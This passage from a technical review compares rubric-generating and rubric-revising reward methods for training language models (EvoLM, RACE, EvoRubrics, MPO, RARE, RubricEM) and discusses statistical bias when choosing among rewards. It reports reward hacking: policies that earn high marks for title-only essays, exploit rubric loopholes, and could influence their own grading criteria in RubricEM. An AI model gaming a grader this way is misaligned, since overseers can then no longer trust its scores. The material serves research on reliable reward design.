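The temporal setting with the closest answers produced the most accurate rubrics of the three, even though its labels should be the least reliable. The differences are small enough to be noise, but nothing in the table suggests that rubric accuracy depends much on whether the later answer is better. Some of the improvement may come from learning to write criteria that a small judge can apply consistently.

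### What the trained rubrics check

The rubrics became more concrete. Across 100 test prompts, the share of criteria that name a specific expected value rose from 7 percent before training to 19 percent after, while the share that are bare labels such as "Keyword Frequency" fell from 22 percent to almost none. For a question about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the final rubric puts 80 percent of the weight on whether the answer gives the correct area, 144, which a small judge can check much more reliably than it can follow a proof.

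*EvoLM* attributes this change to the margin reward, but at least the heavy weight probably came from the prompt's instruction to give a decisive criterion a weight such as 0.8. The rubric for the rectangle question already had that weight at step 100. The writer has no answer key, so it must work out the expected value itself. When it gets the value wrong, the criterion rewards the policy for making the same mistake, and the policy is likely to make it because both roles use the same model.

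When a question has no single answer, the margin reward can shift a rubric's weight toward whatever is easy to check. One prompt asked for a summary of AI's effect on software development, with exact rules about paragraphs, titles and keywords. The untrained model's rubric gave those rules half the weight, while the trained model's rubric gave them 80 percent and left 20 percent for the content. *EvoLM* explains that a small judge can check constraints more reliably than it can assess content. The shift therefore makes the scores more dependable, even though the content is still just as important to the reader.

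A variant with a different prompt shows a similar shift. Its rubrics grew from about 5 criteria to 11 during training, and the share of criteria that mention correctness fell from 26 to 10 percent. The number of correctness criteria per rubric hardly changed, at a little over one, while the number of others rose from fewer than four to about ten. The paper argues that specific checks replaced general ones, but only 7 percent of the criteria in this variant's final rubrics contain specific values. These counts are rough because they come from keyword matching.

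### RACE and the direction of the old rubric

Under the fixed schedule that Chen and colleagues tested, the share of tied groups eventually rose to 44 percent. Ties can happen because temporal contrast rewards the rubric writer for separating new answers from old ones, while GRPO relies on score differences among the new answers. If all eight current answers meet a criterion that none of the earlier answers met, the criterion gets the largest possible margin, but the current answers tie on it and the policy learns nothing from it.

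Their run may not match the original closely. At step 1,000, 82 percent of its rubrics had a valid format and the criteria averaged 60 characters, whereas *EvoLM* reports 99 percent and 112 characters.

When a group's scores barely differ, Chen and colleagues' system, RACE, leaves the group out of the policy update and checks whether the answers are nearly identical in wording and meaning. If they aren't, it attributes the tie to the rubric and stores the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers for training the rubric writer. RACE switches to rubric training when too many groups have uniformly high scores, and returns to policy training when the rubrics stop improving.

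During rubric training, each new rubric earns

reward = new margin / max(old margin, 0.05), limited to between −1 and 1

The old margin is the difference between the two stored answers' scores under the old rubric. The new margin is the same difference under the new rubric, and it is positive only if the new rubric ranks the answers in the same order as the old one. Suppose the old rubric scored the answers 0.84 and 0.82. A new rubric that scores them 0.70 and 0.40 earns the maximum reward, 1, and one that scores them 0.40 and 0.70 earns −1. If the old margin was 0.20, a new rubric earns the maximum by matching it. Widening the margin raises the reward above what matching it would earn only when the old margin was below 0.05.

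The old rubric thus determines which answer should win, even though RACE stored the pair because that rubric had failed to separate the group properly. If eight answers are equally good and the judge's scores contain random errors, one answer will still score highest. The highest and lowest of eight purely random, normally distributed scores differ by nearly three standard deviations on average. RACE would then reward new rubrics for reproducing that random order and penalize any that reversed it. If all eight scores tie, an arbitrary tie-breaking rule sets the order. Chen and colleagues report that the old rubric's scores differed by less than 0.025 in 5 percent of the pairs, so exact and near ties were uncommon in the rubric training they analyzed, but larger gaps can also come from noise.

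With RACE, about 24.5 percent of groups tied, and that share did not trend upward. In nearly all of these groups, every answer scored at least 0.8. Chen and colleagues conclude that the policy had improved until every answer met the criteria. That explanation doesn't fit the start of training very well, because at step 50, 74 percent of all groups already had every answer at 0.8 or above, almost the same as the 76 percent at step 700. Easy criteria or a lenient judge could produce the same pattern without any improvement in the policy.

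RACE outperformed *EvoLM* on outside tests. Its policies averaged 73.0 percent on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3, and its rubrics scored 49.2 percent on RewardBench 2, compared with 46.0. The rubrics still scored higher when GPT-5.4 replaced the small judge. Much of the gain in policy scores depends on skipping uninformative groups. When RACE trained the policy on every group, the average fell to 70.8 percent, even though the writer still trained on the stored failures.

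### Spread without a direction

EvoRubrics, Ding and colleagues' system, does not require a preferred answer. The policy writes four answers, the rubric writer writes four rubrics, and the judge scores every answer under every rubric. A quarter of each rubric's reward comes from the standard deviation of the four scores given under it. The rest is split equally among varied criteria, similarity to an expert-written rubric, and useful revisions.

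If a rubric flipped every score, so that the best answer came last, the standard deviation would stay the same. This matters because a rubric can penalize useful advice. When a user asked for a short summary of urgent warning signs in severe throat swelling, one rubric generated in the training runs took away 6 points if the answer gave clear instructions on when to seek emergency care.

In this case, the wrong sign gives a slightly higher standard deviation. Suppose two of the four answers give those instructions and the answers tie on everything else. The raw scores of the two pairs then differ by 6 points whether the criterion adds or subtracts points. But Ding and colleagues divide each score by the total positive points, which is 32 for this rubric and would be 38 if the criterion were positive. The standard deviation is therefore 3/32 = 0.094 with the minus sign and 3/38 = 0.079 with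 the plus sign.

The comparison with the expert rubric should discourage such mistakes. A drop of one point on its ten-point similarity scale would lower the rubric's reward by far more than the wrong sign raises it, provided the model making the comparison detects the sign. The minus sign may also come from the prompt, which requires roughly equal numbers of rewards and penalties.

Ding and colleagues also trained a version without expert rubrics, which judged revisions by the generated rubric itself. The training questions came from HealthBench, and one test used harder cases from it. All the trained policies were first trained to imitate a stronger model's answers. The first two columns show the percentage of available points earned, the third shows a score out of ten, and the last shows the percentage of instructions followed in full.

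| Policy (Qwen3-4B) | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.5 | 56.0 | 7.82 | 47.8 |
| After imitation | 23.8 | 45.7 | 7.50 | 38.8 |
| Trained on fixed expert rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 6.04 | 32.5 |
| EvoRubrics without expert rubrics | 34.0 | 41.7 | 6.55 | 34.5 |
| EvoRubrics with expert rubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.74 | 53.9 |

Without the expert rubrics, the policy gained on HealthBench and lost on the other three tests. The table shows that the expert rubrics helped EvoRubrics a great deal, but it doesn't show that rewarding spread alone caused the losses. The rubric writer may have settled on criteria too narrow to help elsewhere, but training on fixed expert rubrics caused similar losses, and the imitation stage had already caused part of them. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment once.

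Other systems use the spread of scores to choose among criteria instead of training a model to write them. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to research questions on the web and write long reports. At every training step, GPT-4.1 reads the model's answers and proposes criteria for strengths that the current rubric misses and for faults such as copying sources word for word. The system removes any new criterion that gives every answer the same score, ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores, and keeps the highest. GPT-4.1 decides whether a criterion rewards or penalizes, so the spread determines only which criteria are kept. A separate set of criteria, based on a web search done before training, is used throughout.

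*EvoRubric* (2026), a different system from EvoRubrics, acknowledges that a criterion can separate answers by demanding something the question doesn't support. A frozen copy of the initial policy therefore checks each criterion for validity, and the system also rewards rubrics whose scores agree with other rubrics' scores for the same answers. The agreement check can catch an odd criterion in one rubric but not a mistake that most of the rubrics share.

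### Weighting criteria like exam questions

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, leave the wording alone and adjust how much each verdict counts. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where some questions are harder than others and some distinguish strong students from weak ones more sharply. Here a small network reads each criterion and predicts its difficulty, *b*, and its discrimination, *a*. An answer of quality z then meets the criterion with probability

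Φ(a(z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is one half when z equals b, and it changes more steeply around that point when *a* is large. The method finds the z that best explains all the verdicts on an answer, with a prior that pulls it toward the average, and uses that z as the training reward. Two answers with the same point total can therefore receive different rewards. The network keeps updating as the policy changes.

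This quality has no definition outside the criteria, so z in effect measures whatever they have in common. The method also requires *a* to be positive, which assumes that better answers are always more likely to meet a criterion. If worse answers meet a criterion more often, its weight can shrink toward zero but can't become negative.

Yazdani and colleagues corrupted some of the judge's verdicts to test how well the method copes with errors. When the errors affected particular criteria, the method's advantages stayed closer to the clean ones than those from counting the criteria met. When the errors affected every criterion equally, or made the judge's leniency depend on the answer's length, counting worked slightly better. This fits the concern about z, because an error shared by all the criteria can be mistaken for quality.

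With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, the method raised the share of criteria met across four datasets from 73.4 percent with ordinary GRPO to 75.1 percent. With two other policies, the difference was 0.2 points or less. The method also reduces the amount of judging needed. In 52 to 81 percent of cases, depending on the dataset and policy, a criterion received the same verdict for every answer in the group. When the system checked only the half of the criteria it expected to be most informative, the trained policy came within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with full judging.

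### A test on five criteria

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the throat-swelling question, with A the best and D the worst. The table uses five invented criteria, each worth one point, to show what each of these rewards would select. For each criterion, it gives the standard deviation of the scores, how many of the six possible pairs are ranked correctly and how many wrongly (the others tie), and the expected margin under temporal contrast.

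| Criterion | Met by | Standard deviation | Pairs right | Pairs wrong | Earlier answers that met it | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises emergency care if breathing is difficult | A, B, C, D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Names drooling as a warning sign | A, B | 0.50 | 4 | 0 | 45% | +0.05 |
| Keeps the summary short, as the user asked | A, B | 0.50 | 4 | 0 | 80% | −0.30 |
| Uses headings | A, D | 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 30% | +0.20 |
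| Explains possible causes at length | C, D | 0.50 | 0 | 4 | 20% | +0.30 |

The emergency advice may matter most to the patient, but it earns nothing under either reward. DR Tulu would remove this criterion if GPT-4.1 had proposed it during training, and keep it if it belonged to the permanent set. Removing it does no harm while every answer includes the advice, but if the policy later stopped giving it, the rubric would not penalize the omission.

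A reward based on standard deviation gives the same reward to the other four criteria, even though one ranks four pairs wrongly and two each rank four pairs correctly. Temporal contrast does worse. Because the answers have been getting longer, it gives the highest reward to the criterion that favours long explanations and penalizes the one that requires a short summary.

RACE's choice depends on the old rubric. If that rubric ranked A above D, a new rubric that checks for drooling earns the maximum reward. If it ranked D above A, the same new rubric earns −1, and one that rewards long explanations earns the maximum. Item response theory would probably handle this example best. Two criteria favour A and B, so the criterion about causes would tend to lose its weight. But if the rubric had three criteria that favoured long answers and only one about drooling, the drooling criterion would be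 more likely to lose weight.

So rewarding rubrics for telling answers apart can produce criteria that the policy can learn from, but showing that learning from them improves the answers requires separate evidence.

### The defence from results

The table shows possible failures but not how often they happen. Defenders of discriminative rewards can reply that a rubric writer whose rubrics mostly rewarded wrong answers would do badly on outside tests, and several systems have done well on them.

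The most relevant evidence comes from labels that the writer never saw. *EvoLM*'s training raised the accuracy of its rubrics on RewardBench 2 by about 20 points with the small judge. A larger judge, Qwen3-8B, scored 62.4 percent with the trained writer's rubrics and 39.7 percent with the untrained writer's. On medical questions, which the training data didn't focus on, the small judge agreed with rankings based on physicians' rubrics in 58.4 percent of pairs, up from 53.0 percent before training. Improvements this broad would be surprising if the writer had learned only to reward recent habits such as length or headings.

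Nearly half of the total gain in RewardBench 2 accuracy appeared only when the writer also earned a format reward for valid rubrics. Without that reward, accuracy stayed at about 37 to 38 percent, whether the writer's main reward was a margin or just a 1 or 0 for ranking a pair correctly. With it, accuracy rose to 46.0 percent. Results with other models were uneven. With OLMo-3-7B as the judge, accuracy rose by only 3.4 points, and with Mistral-7B it fell slightly. When Llama-3.1-8B replaced Qwen3-8B as both policy and writer, its rubrics ended up less accurate than those it wrote without training.

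The results for trained policies are similar but less informative about direction. *DR Tulu* reports the largest gain. Reinforcement learning raised its policy's average from 53.9 to 65.6 on four benchmarks that use human-written or human-verified rubrics. Those rubrics stayed fixed during training, so a policy that had only learned the evolving criteria should not have improved so much. However, the gain comes from the whole method, which also includes permanent criteria and separate rewards for search and citations.

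*EvoLM*'s rubrics also helped policies that weren't used to train the rubric writer. Qwen3-4B averaged 65.2 percent with them, compared with 64.4 with rubrics from GPT-4.1, and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 46.9 percent, compared with 45.7. On OLMo-3-7B, training a rubric writer alongside the policy made almost no difference. The policy averaged 64.0 percent, compared with 63.9 with an untrained writer's rubrics. The version of *EvoLM* that rewarded only correct ranking produced a policy that averaged 69.5 percent, slightly above the main version, although only 23 percent of that version's rubrics had a valid format by the end of training. These policy scores are therefore again weak evidence about whether the rubrics rank answers correctly.

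EvoRubrics shows how far the two kinds of evidence can diverge. With the 4-billion-parameter model, its policy gained 14 points on HealthBench. But when Ding and colleagues used the same rubric writer to choose between pairs of answers that people had compared, its choices matched theirs in 51.9 percent of cases, barely better than chance. Most of those pairs concerned coding, science and general conversation, and the writer had trained on medical questions, so its medical rubrics may be better. People could label a few hundred of the answer pairs that EvoLM or RACE uses for training, to measure how often the preferred answer is actually the better one.

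## Rewriting the rubric while the model trains

EvoLM and RACE use a numerical reward to train their rubric writers, but other systems simply ask a language model to revise the rubric. Every few batches, the model reads some of the policy's recent answers and their scores, then rewrites the judge's prompt. *Toward Evaluative Thinking* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early system of this kind, Meta Policy Optimization (MPO). Its rewriting model is instructed to find answers that scored too high and close the loopholes. That model receives no reward for the final policy's performance, and its parameters never change.

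RARE and RubricEM, the other main systems in this section, also revise criteria without measuring how well a policy trained on them performs.

### One revision, step by step

In MPO's essay experiment, the policy has 1.5 billion parameters, while the judge and the rewriter each have 32 or 72 billion. The judge starts with a prompt of a few lines to score the essay from 0 to 5, focusing on its "discourse". A longer handwritten prompt describes discourse as flow, organization and balance.

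After every ten batches of 64 essays, the rewriter receives a random sample of the essays written since the last revision. It also sees the task description, the writing instructions, the current rubric and the judge's scores. If the task has reference solutions, it sees those too. It then works in three stages:

1. **Analysis:** for each essay, it checks whether the score is inflated, whether the criteria miss anything important and whether the points add up.
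2. **Refinement:** it turns each analysis into a new version of the rubric, with point values, examples and deductions.
3. **Merging:** it combines these versions into one rubric, which the judge uses for the next ten batches.

One pass through the 26,013 training prompts gives 40 revisions.

One prompt asked for an essay arguing that the US Drug Enforcement Agency does more harm than good. The policy replied that it was ready and asked for the essay instruction, and the judge gave this reply 3 points out of 5. The rewriter recommended zero because the reply contained no essay. It then added a ten-point criterion that gives no points to text that ignores the claim or is far too short.

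The analysis prompt includes a check for inflated scores but not for scores that are too low, and it calls for strict penalties for severe errors. Rubrics could therefore become stricter over time even if the original scores were fair.

### Essays and three other tasks

Kim, Park and colleagues trained their policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method than GRPO that compares rewards with a learned estimate instead of a group average. They compared MPO with three fixed prompts: the short starting prompt, a long rubric written by education experts, and a prompt refined with GPT-4o using a method called AutoPrompt. To rank the trained policies, they had GPT-4o compare pairs of their essays and converted the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. The MPO policies in this table were trained with the larger rewriter. Each row is a separate tournament, so ratings are comparable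 only within a row.

| Judge | MPO | Starting prompt | Expert rubric | AutoPrompt | Untrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | 1168 | 984 | 1084 | 970 | 794 |
| 72 billion parameters | 1244 | 1111 | 706 | 1050 | 889 |

The ratings imply that MPO's essays would beat the runner-up's in 62 percent of comparisons with the smaller judge and 68 percent with the larger one. In a separate comparison, a larger rewriter added 32 or 52 points, depending on the judge, and a larger judge added 12 or 32.

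With the larger judge, training on the expert rubric failed. The policy often wrote only a title, yet the judge still gave it 4 or 5 points out of 5. MPO's policies also sometimes wrote title-only essays or answered in Chinese, but later revisions to the rubric corrected these faults. This is the best argument for revising during training, since a fixed prompt can't be corrected when the policy starts exploiting a loophole. But the argument rests on one failed configuration, which the researchers repeated twice with the same random seed.

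They also compared MPO with a prompt that researchers had revised by hand over more than 60 training runs. The researchers watched how the same small model exploited each version, then adjusted the criteria to match human scores more closely. This comes close to tuning written instructions by full training runs, with people revising the prompt between runs. MPO's policies still rated higher, by 1039 to 894 with the smaller judge and 1064 to 1003 with the larger. But the handwritten prompt covers only flow, organization and balance. If GPT-4o's ratings also depended on evidence and argument, MPO's broader rubric had an advantage.

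On the other three tasks, the judge and the rewriter both had 32 billion parameters. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person.

| Task and measure | Untrained policy | Starting prompt | AutoPrompt | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of US bills, ROUGE-1 | 41.9 | 46.0 | 45.9 | 48.0 |
| Summaries of US bills, Elo | 819 | 953 | 1149 | 1079 |
| Ethical verdicts, accuracy | 33.8% | 63.8% | 58.7% | 68.6% |
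| Competition mathematics, accuracy | 17.9% | 48.8% | 49.3% | 50.4% |

The ethics result is the most informative because it uses community verdicts that played no part in the reward. About half the time, the mathematics reward depended only on the final answer, so the rubric had less influence. The policy trained with MPO solved 81 more of the 5,056 mathematics problems than the one trained with the starting prompt.

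AutoPrompt's summaries won more of the comparisons judged by GPT-4o than MPO's did. Kim, Park and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may favor policies trained on a rubric it helped write. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o rated AutoPrompt's essays below those from the starting prompt.

### What the revisions added

The average length of a rubric item jumped after the first revision, kept rising over the next five to ten revisions, and then levelled off. Most of the meaningful changes also came in that early period. Revising on a fixed schedule may therefore waste effort, and Chen and colleagues add that it can change a rubric too early or too late.

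One final essay rubric has nine categories worth 125 points. Content and argumentation get 30 points, and the two categories for structure, coherence and clarity get 25 between them. That is only a fifth of the total, although the starting prompt focused on discourse. This is *rubric drift*, a gradual change in what a rubric rewards as it is revised during training. The final rubric may describe a good essay better, but it measures something different from the original.

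Some additions to the rubrics came from individual samples. The essay rubric's example of a serious factual error is an essay that calls CEMEX, a cement company, a major sugar producer. The summary rubric's description of full marks mentions a ban on certifying election results without counting provisional ballots, which is relevant to very few bills. The ethics rubric requires the verdict to appear inside the right tags for full marks on logical coherence, though this is a formatting requirement.

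The growing point total may itself have affected training. Kim, Park and colleagues trained on raw totals, and PPO usually includes a penalty for moving away from the initial model. If the penalty's weight stays fixed, it counts for one twenty-fifth as much against a 125-point rubric as against a 5-point one. Some of MPO's advantage could therefore come from a relatively weaker penalty instead of better criteria.

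### Replacing only satisfied criteria

MPO can rewrite any part of the rubric, including criteria that still work well, whereas *RARE* revises only criteria that every current answer satisfies. Its policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, writes eight video scripts for each request, and the judge scores them on three to eight criteria. If all eight scripts get full marks on a criterion, GPT-5.4 may replace it with one that covers a difference in quality the remaining criteria miss. GPT-5.4 can replace up to three criteria at a time. The judge then scores the same scripts on the new criteria, and GRPO uses those scores immediately. Each new criterion has the same maximum score as the one it replaces, so the rubric's maximum total stays fixed.

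In one case, all eight scripts contained every element the user had requested, so GPT-5.4 replaced the criterion for including those elements with one about whether the story explained its events. A script that revealed its ghost to be a fear of failure scored zero because the supernatural events still made no sense.

*RARE* compares three kinds of replacement. One rewards the absence of a flaw seen in the current scripts, one rewards a desired quality, and one mixes the two. It also tests one shared rubric per type of video, revised five times per run. GPT-5.4 graded the final scripts on twelve fixed measures. The table gives averages over three types of video and four training seeds.

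| Source of the training reward | Script quality (0–100) |
|---|---|
| No training | 63.7 |
| Fixed rubric for each request | 72.0 |
| RARE, replacements target flaws | 75.8 |
| RARE, mixed replacements | 74.6 |
| RARE, replacements target desired qualities | 74.0 |
| DR Tulu's method, adapted | 70.4 |
| Fixed shared rubric | 72.8 |
| RARE, shared rubric | 73.9 |
| MPO, adapted | 71.6 |

Replacement criteria aimed at flaws gave the scripts different scores in 78 percent of cases, compared with 68 percent for those aimed at desired qualities. They also lasted longer. Among criteria that had lowered at least one script's score, 24 percent of those aimed at flaws were fully satisfied when the same request came up again, compared with 34 percent of those aimed at desired qualities.

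The adapted versions of MPO and DR Tulu's method did worse than the matching fixed rubrics, so revising a rubric during training doesn't always help. This isn't a fair test of the original MPO, which used PPO and revised its essay rubric 40 times. The adapted version used GRPO, which divides out any growth in the point total, and made five revisions.

GPT-5.4 wrote the replacements and graded the final scripts, so the gains could partly reflect its own biases. Human judgments reduce this concern. Five computer science students compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred RARE's script in 38 pairs and the fixed rubric's in 13, and were undecided on nine.

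*RARE* also tests a single revision directly. For each type of video, training split into two branches at the first accepted change to the shared rubric. One branch kept the old rubric and the other used the new one, with the same starting policy and the same order of data. The new rubric's advantage grew from 0.12 points after five steps to 0.79 after twenty. The comparison measures how a rubric edit affects later training, information that MPO's rewriter never receives. But the branches ran for only twenty steps, and *RARE* didn't use the comparison to choose which rubric to keep.

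### A changing store of criteria

*RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) keeps a separate store of criteria for each training question. The policy researches questions on the web in four stages: planning, research, review and writing the answer. The judge, Gemini-3-Flash, compares eight attempts at a question, proposes criteria for each stage and then scores every attempt. Each stage can hold two or three of these changing criteria, and the system drops any excess by removing those whose scores vary least. This selection rule has the same weaknesses as other discriminative rewards. A set of permanent criteria also applies to the final answer.

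The judge can read the rubrics the policy writes for itself while planning, and can draw new criteria from them. The policy could therefore influence the standard used to grade it. To guard against this, the judge's instructions forbid it to score an attempt by that attempt's own rubric or to reward an attempt for following a weak plan. They also forbid criteria that only check for formatting tags or fit one attempt's wording.

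Reinforcement learning raised the policy's average on four benchmarks from 49.2 to 55.5. To find out why, Li and colleagues ran four versions for 600 steps each. The baseline used changing criteria for the final answer only. Adding criteria for the earlier stages raised the average, as did training the policy to write reusable lessons from past attempts. The version with both had the highest average. All four versions used changing criteria, so the experiment can't show whether changing criteria are better than fixed ones.

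### Rubric drift and unreliable judges

A judge can also become less reliable while its rubric stays the same, because the policy starts to write answers that the judge misjudges. For example, the expert rubric never changed, but the larger judge gave high marks to the title-only essays, which plainly didn't meet it.

Reward models have the same problem. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes retraining a reward model so that it can still tell answers apart as the policy changes. *EvoRS* (2026) recommends testing rewards on answers the policy writes during training, not only on a fixed set. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) hypothesizes that judges trained to reason before scoring may learn reasoning that works only on familiar answers. In one of that paper's runs, the policy's answers became so uniform that 94 percent of those from the best checkpoint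 opened with the same line.

Developers can detect rubric drift by having the judge score the same answers under different versions of the rubric. To detect an unreliable judge, they have to keep the rubric fixed and check whether the judge agrees with people less often on later answers than on earlier ones. Rewriting the rubric can correct an unreliable judge, but each rewrite may add to the drift.

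### Why the reward curve can mislead

Let S(t, k) be the average score of the policy's answers at time t under version k of the rubric. With a fixed rubric, a rising reward at least means that the answers score better by the same standard. When the rubric changes too, the reward curve goes from S(0, 0) to S(1, 1), and the difference has two parts:

S(1, 1) − S(0, 0) = [S(1, 0) − S(0, 0)] + [S(1, 1) − S(1, 0)]

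The first bracket is the change in score from the old answers to the new ones under the old rubric. The second is the change in the new answers' score when the rubric is switched. Rescoring the old answers with the new rubric gives S(0, 1), which shows whether the policy has also improved by the new standard. The table gives three invented cases.

| Case | Old answers, old rubric | New answers, old rubric | Old answers, new rubric | New answers, new rubric |
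|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better by both rubrics | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Better only by the new rubric | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Same answers, more lenient rubric | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The reward curve falls in the first case, even though the policy improves by both standards. In the other two, the curve rises from 0.70 to 0.80, although one policy gets worse by the old standard and the other doesn't change. Dividing each score by the maximum puts the rubrics on the same scale but doesn't make a point equally hard to earn under each one.

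Kim, Park and colleagues ran this kind of check on 1,000 test essays, using early and late versions of the prompt to score essays from different points in training. Scores generally rose during training whichever version they used, so the policy also improved by the original standard. Later versions scored the same essays lower, which the researchers attribute to more detailed criteria that catch subtler flaws. But a rubric that demanded historical context from every essay would also lower scores. Only a comparison with trusted grades could show whether the stricter scores are more accurate.

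*RARE* reports a related check on whether the policy still meets the criteria it no longer trains on. Of the newly written scripts, 87 percent fully met the replaced criteria halfway through training and 90 percent at the end, so the policy didn't forget them. But all eight scripts met them in only 56 percent of groups halfway through and 66 percent at the end. In the remaining groups, the old criteria could still have distinguished between scripts. Some replacements were probably premature, because eight scripts are a small sample. If the policy meets a criterion 90 percent of the time, all eight scripts will meet it in 43 percent of groups.

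### When the criteria should change

People who grade carefully also change their criteria. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues studied developers setting up automated checks on a language model's outputs. Reading the outputs helped the developers work out what they wanted, and they revised their criteria as they went. The researchers call this *criteria drift* and compare it to teachers updating a rubric when they notice common errors, then regrading earlier work.

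The original rubric doesn't deserve complete deference, because its writers could include only the requirements they had thought of. Whoever wrote MPO's starting prompt surely wanted the policy to write an essay, but the prompt didn't cover replies without one. Adding a criterion that gives those replies zero makes an existing requirement explicit. Reinforcement learning has no real equivalent of regrading, though, because by the time developers rescore old answers, updates based on the old scores have already changed the policy.

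Reading outputs can also mislead graders. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks whether people and language models that revise their criteria after seeing outputs are rethinking their standards or just reacting to those particular outputs. The CEMEX example in MPO's essay rubric looks like such a reaction.

A revision can also weaken a criterion to suit the policy's limitations. In the stent example, a rewriter could change "asks for the patient's location" to "considers the patient's location", so that a remark about regions earned credit. The policy would then have something to learn from, but it wouldn't learn to ask the question, so MetaRubric rejects such rewordings.

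To tell a discovery from an accommodation, developers can test the revised criterion on answers that didn't inspire it, preferably from several other models. If people who don't know where the answers came from prefer those that meet the criterion, it is probably a discovery. If the revision mainly raises the current policy's scores relative to other models', and people see no matching difference in quality, it is probably an accommodation. In *RARE*, people compared finished scripts, so the results support the method as a whole but not any particular criterion.

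### Easy or hard requirements

*RARE*'s rule for individual requests pushes rubrics toward harder requirements, because it replaces criteria that every script meets and keeps criteria that no script meets. An unmet criterion starts to affect training as soon as one script meets it, but too many unmet criteria would leave the policy with little to learn from. Ding and colleagues warn that rubrics can be too strict early in training and give uniformly low scores.

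RubricEM's selection rule favors criteria of medium difficulty, because pass-or-fail scores vary most when half of the attempts pass. When a stage has too many criteria, the rule is as likely to drop those that no attempt meets as those that every attempt meets. *RARE*'s shared-rubric version also adjusts both extremes, making easy criteria stricter and turning overly hard ones into simpler first steps.

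A requirement can be hard for the policy without being important to the user. In the throat-swelling example, *RARE*'s rule could replace the criterion about emergency care, which every answer met, with one about a minor flaw in the explanation. The new criterion would carry the same maximum score. As with DR Tulu's filter, the rubric would then no longer penalize a policy that later left out the advice to seek emergency care.

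The script experiments can't show how serious this risk is over a long run, because each request came up only twice. *RARE* also trained a policy on 500 writing prompts, each of which came up about 13 times. The policy scored 8.34 out of 10 on WritingBench, compared with 8.26 for one trained with a fixed rubric, in a single run of each. The WritingBench score doesn't show whether the policy still met the criteria that had been replaced.

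## When the outer score is noisy, wrong or open to influence

*RARE*'s writing policy beat the fixed-rubric policy by a small margin, and each was trained only once, so luck alone could explain the gap. Luck causes more trouble when a search compares many candidates and keeps the best one. An outer score can also be wrong in a way that extra testing doesn't reveal, and in some systems the policy's behaviour can change what later rounds reward. Most of the evidence on these problems comes from prompt searches, reward models and small simulations. Of the studies below, one tuned reward programs using the results of training runs, but none tuned a judge's rubric that way.

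### The luckiest of eight

Suppose a search trains eight policies, each under a different reward, and every one of them would answer 76 percent of questions correctly in the long run. The developer doesn't know this and tests each policy on 200 questions. The standard error of each measured accuracy is

√(0.76 × 0.24 / 200) = 0.030

or about 3 points. The highest of eight independent, normally distributed errors lies 1.42 standard errors above zero on average. The winner therefore looks about 4.3 points better than it is, and the developer expects 80 percent from a policy that delivers 76. Statisticians call this overestimate the *winner's curse*. Each score is unbiased on its own, and the bias comes from keeping the highest.

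Noise also makes the choice unreliable. If one of the eight policies really were 2 points better than the others, it would get the highest score in only about 28 percent of such searches.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that allows for real differences between candidates. If the true accuracies have a standard deviation of s and the independent measurement errors have a standard deviation of e, the winner's expected overestimate is

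κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

where κ is the average highest value among as many standard normal draws as there are candidates. It is 1.03 for four candidates, 1.42 for eight and 1.77 for sixteen. With s = 0 the formula gives the 4.3 points above. If the true accuracies had a standard deviation of 3 points, the overestimate would fall to about 3 points, because the winner would more often owe its place to quality.

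The policies also share some of their error when they all answer the same 200 questions. An unusually hard set lowers every score without changing the ranking, so only the errors they don't share affect which policy wins. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the 4.3 points would shrink to 3.0. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this overlap by resampling whole questions, keeping all the models' results on each question together. It estimates that the top scores on 14 public leaderboards were between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high. In a check that ranked models on half of the questions and scored them on the other half, the correction cut the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

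### Fresh questions and fresh training runs

A high score can come from lucky questions or a lucky training run. Suppose the eight rewards are equally good on average, but repeated runs with the same reward vary with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Combined with the 3.02 points of noise from the questions, this gives a total of √(3.02² + 1.7²), or about 3.5 points. On average, the highest of the eight scores is then 4.9 points above its reward's true performance. About 3.7 of those points come from the questions and 1.2 from the training run.

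Testing the same policy on new questions removes the 3.7 points on average. The other 1.2 points are real for that policy, which turned out better than usual. They won't recur when the developer trains again with the same reward, so only retraining removes them. Retraining without new questions isn't enough, because the reward may have scored best because it suited those particular questions. A developer who wants to reuse the winning reward therefore needs to retrain and test on new questions. DERL's final test does both by training a fresh policy and using tasks from outside the search.

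In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction for prompt searches, between which candidate looked best on the sample and how well the winner would do on new questions, on average, if someone repeated the whole search. The winner's own score shows only the first.

Reusing a small set of questions for many rounds makes the bias worse. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions, with four new versions per round. The best version replaced the current one if it scored higher on a selection set, and the researchers measured its true accuracy on 600 other questions. After the first round, most rewrites made the instructions worse. The final score on the selection set was 13 to 20 points above the true accuracy when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above when it had 256.

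The most misleading results came from loops that started with good instructions and so had little room to improve. In the first four runs with a newer model, loops with 16 questions reported average gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but true accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one and didn't change on the other. GEPA, the prompt-search method that Quinn and colleagues used on a judge's rubric, also overstated its gains. When it started from its own best program with 16 validation questions, it reported gains of 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

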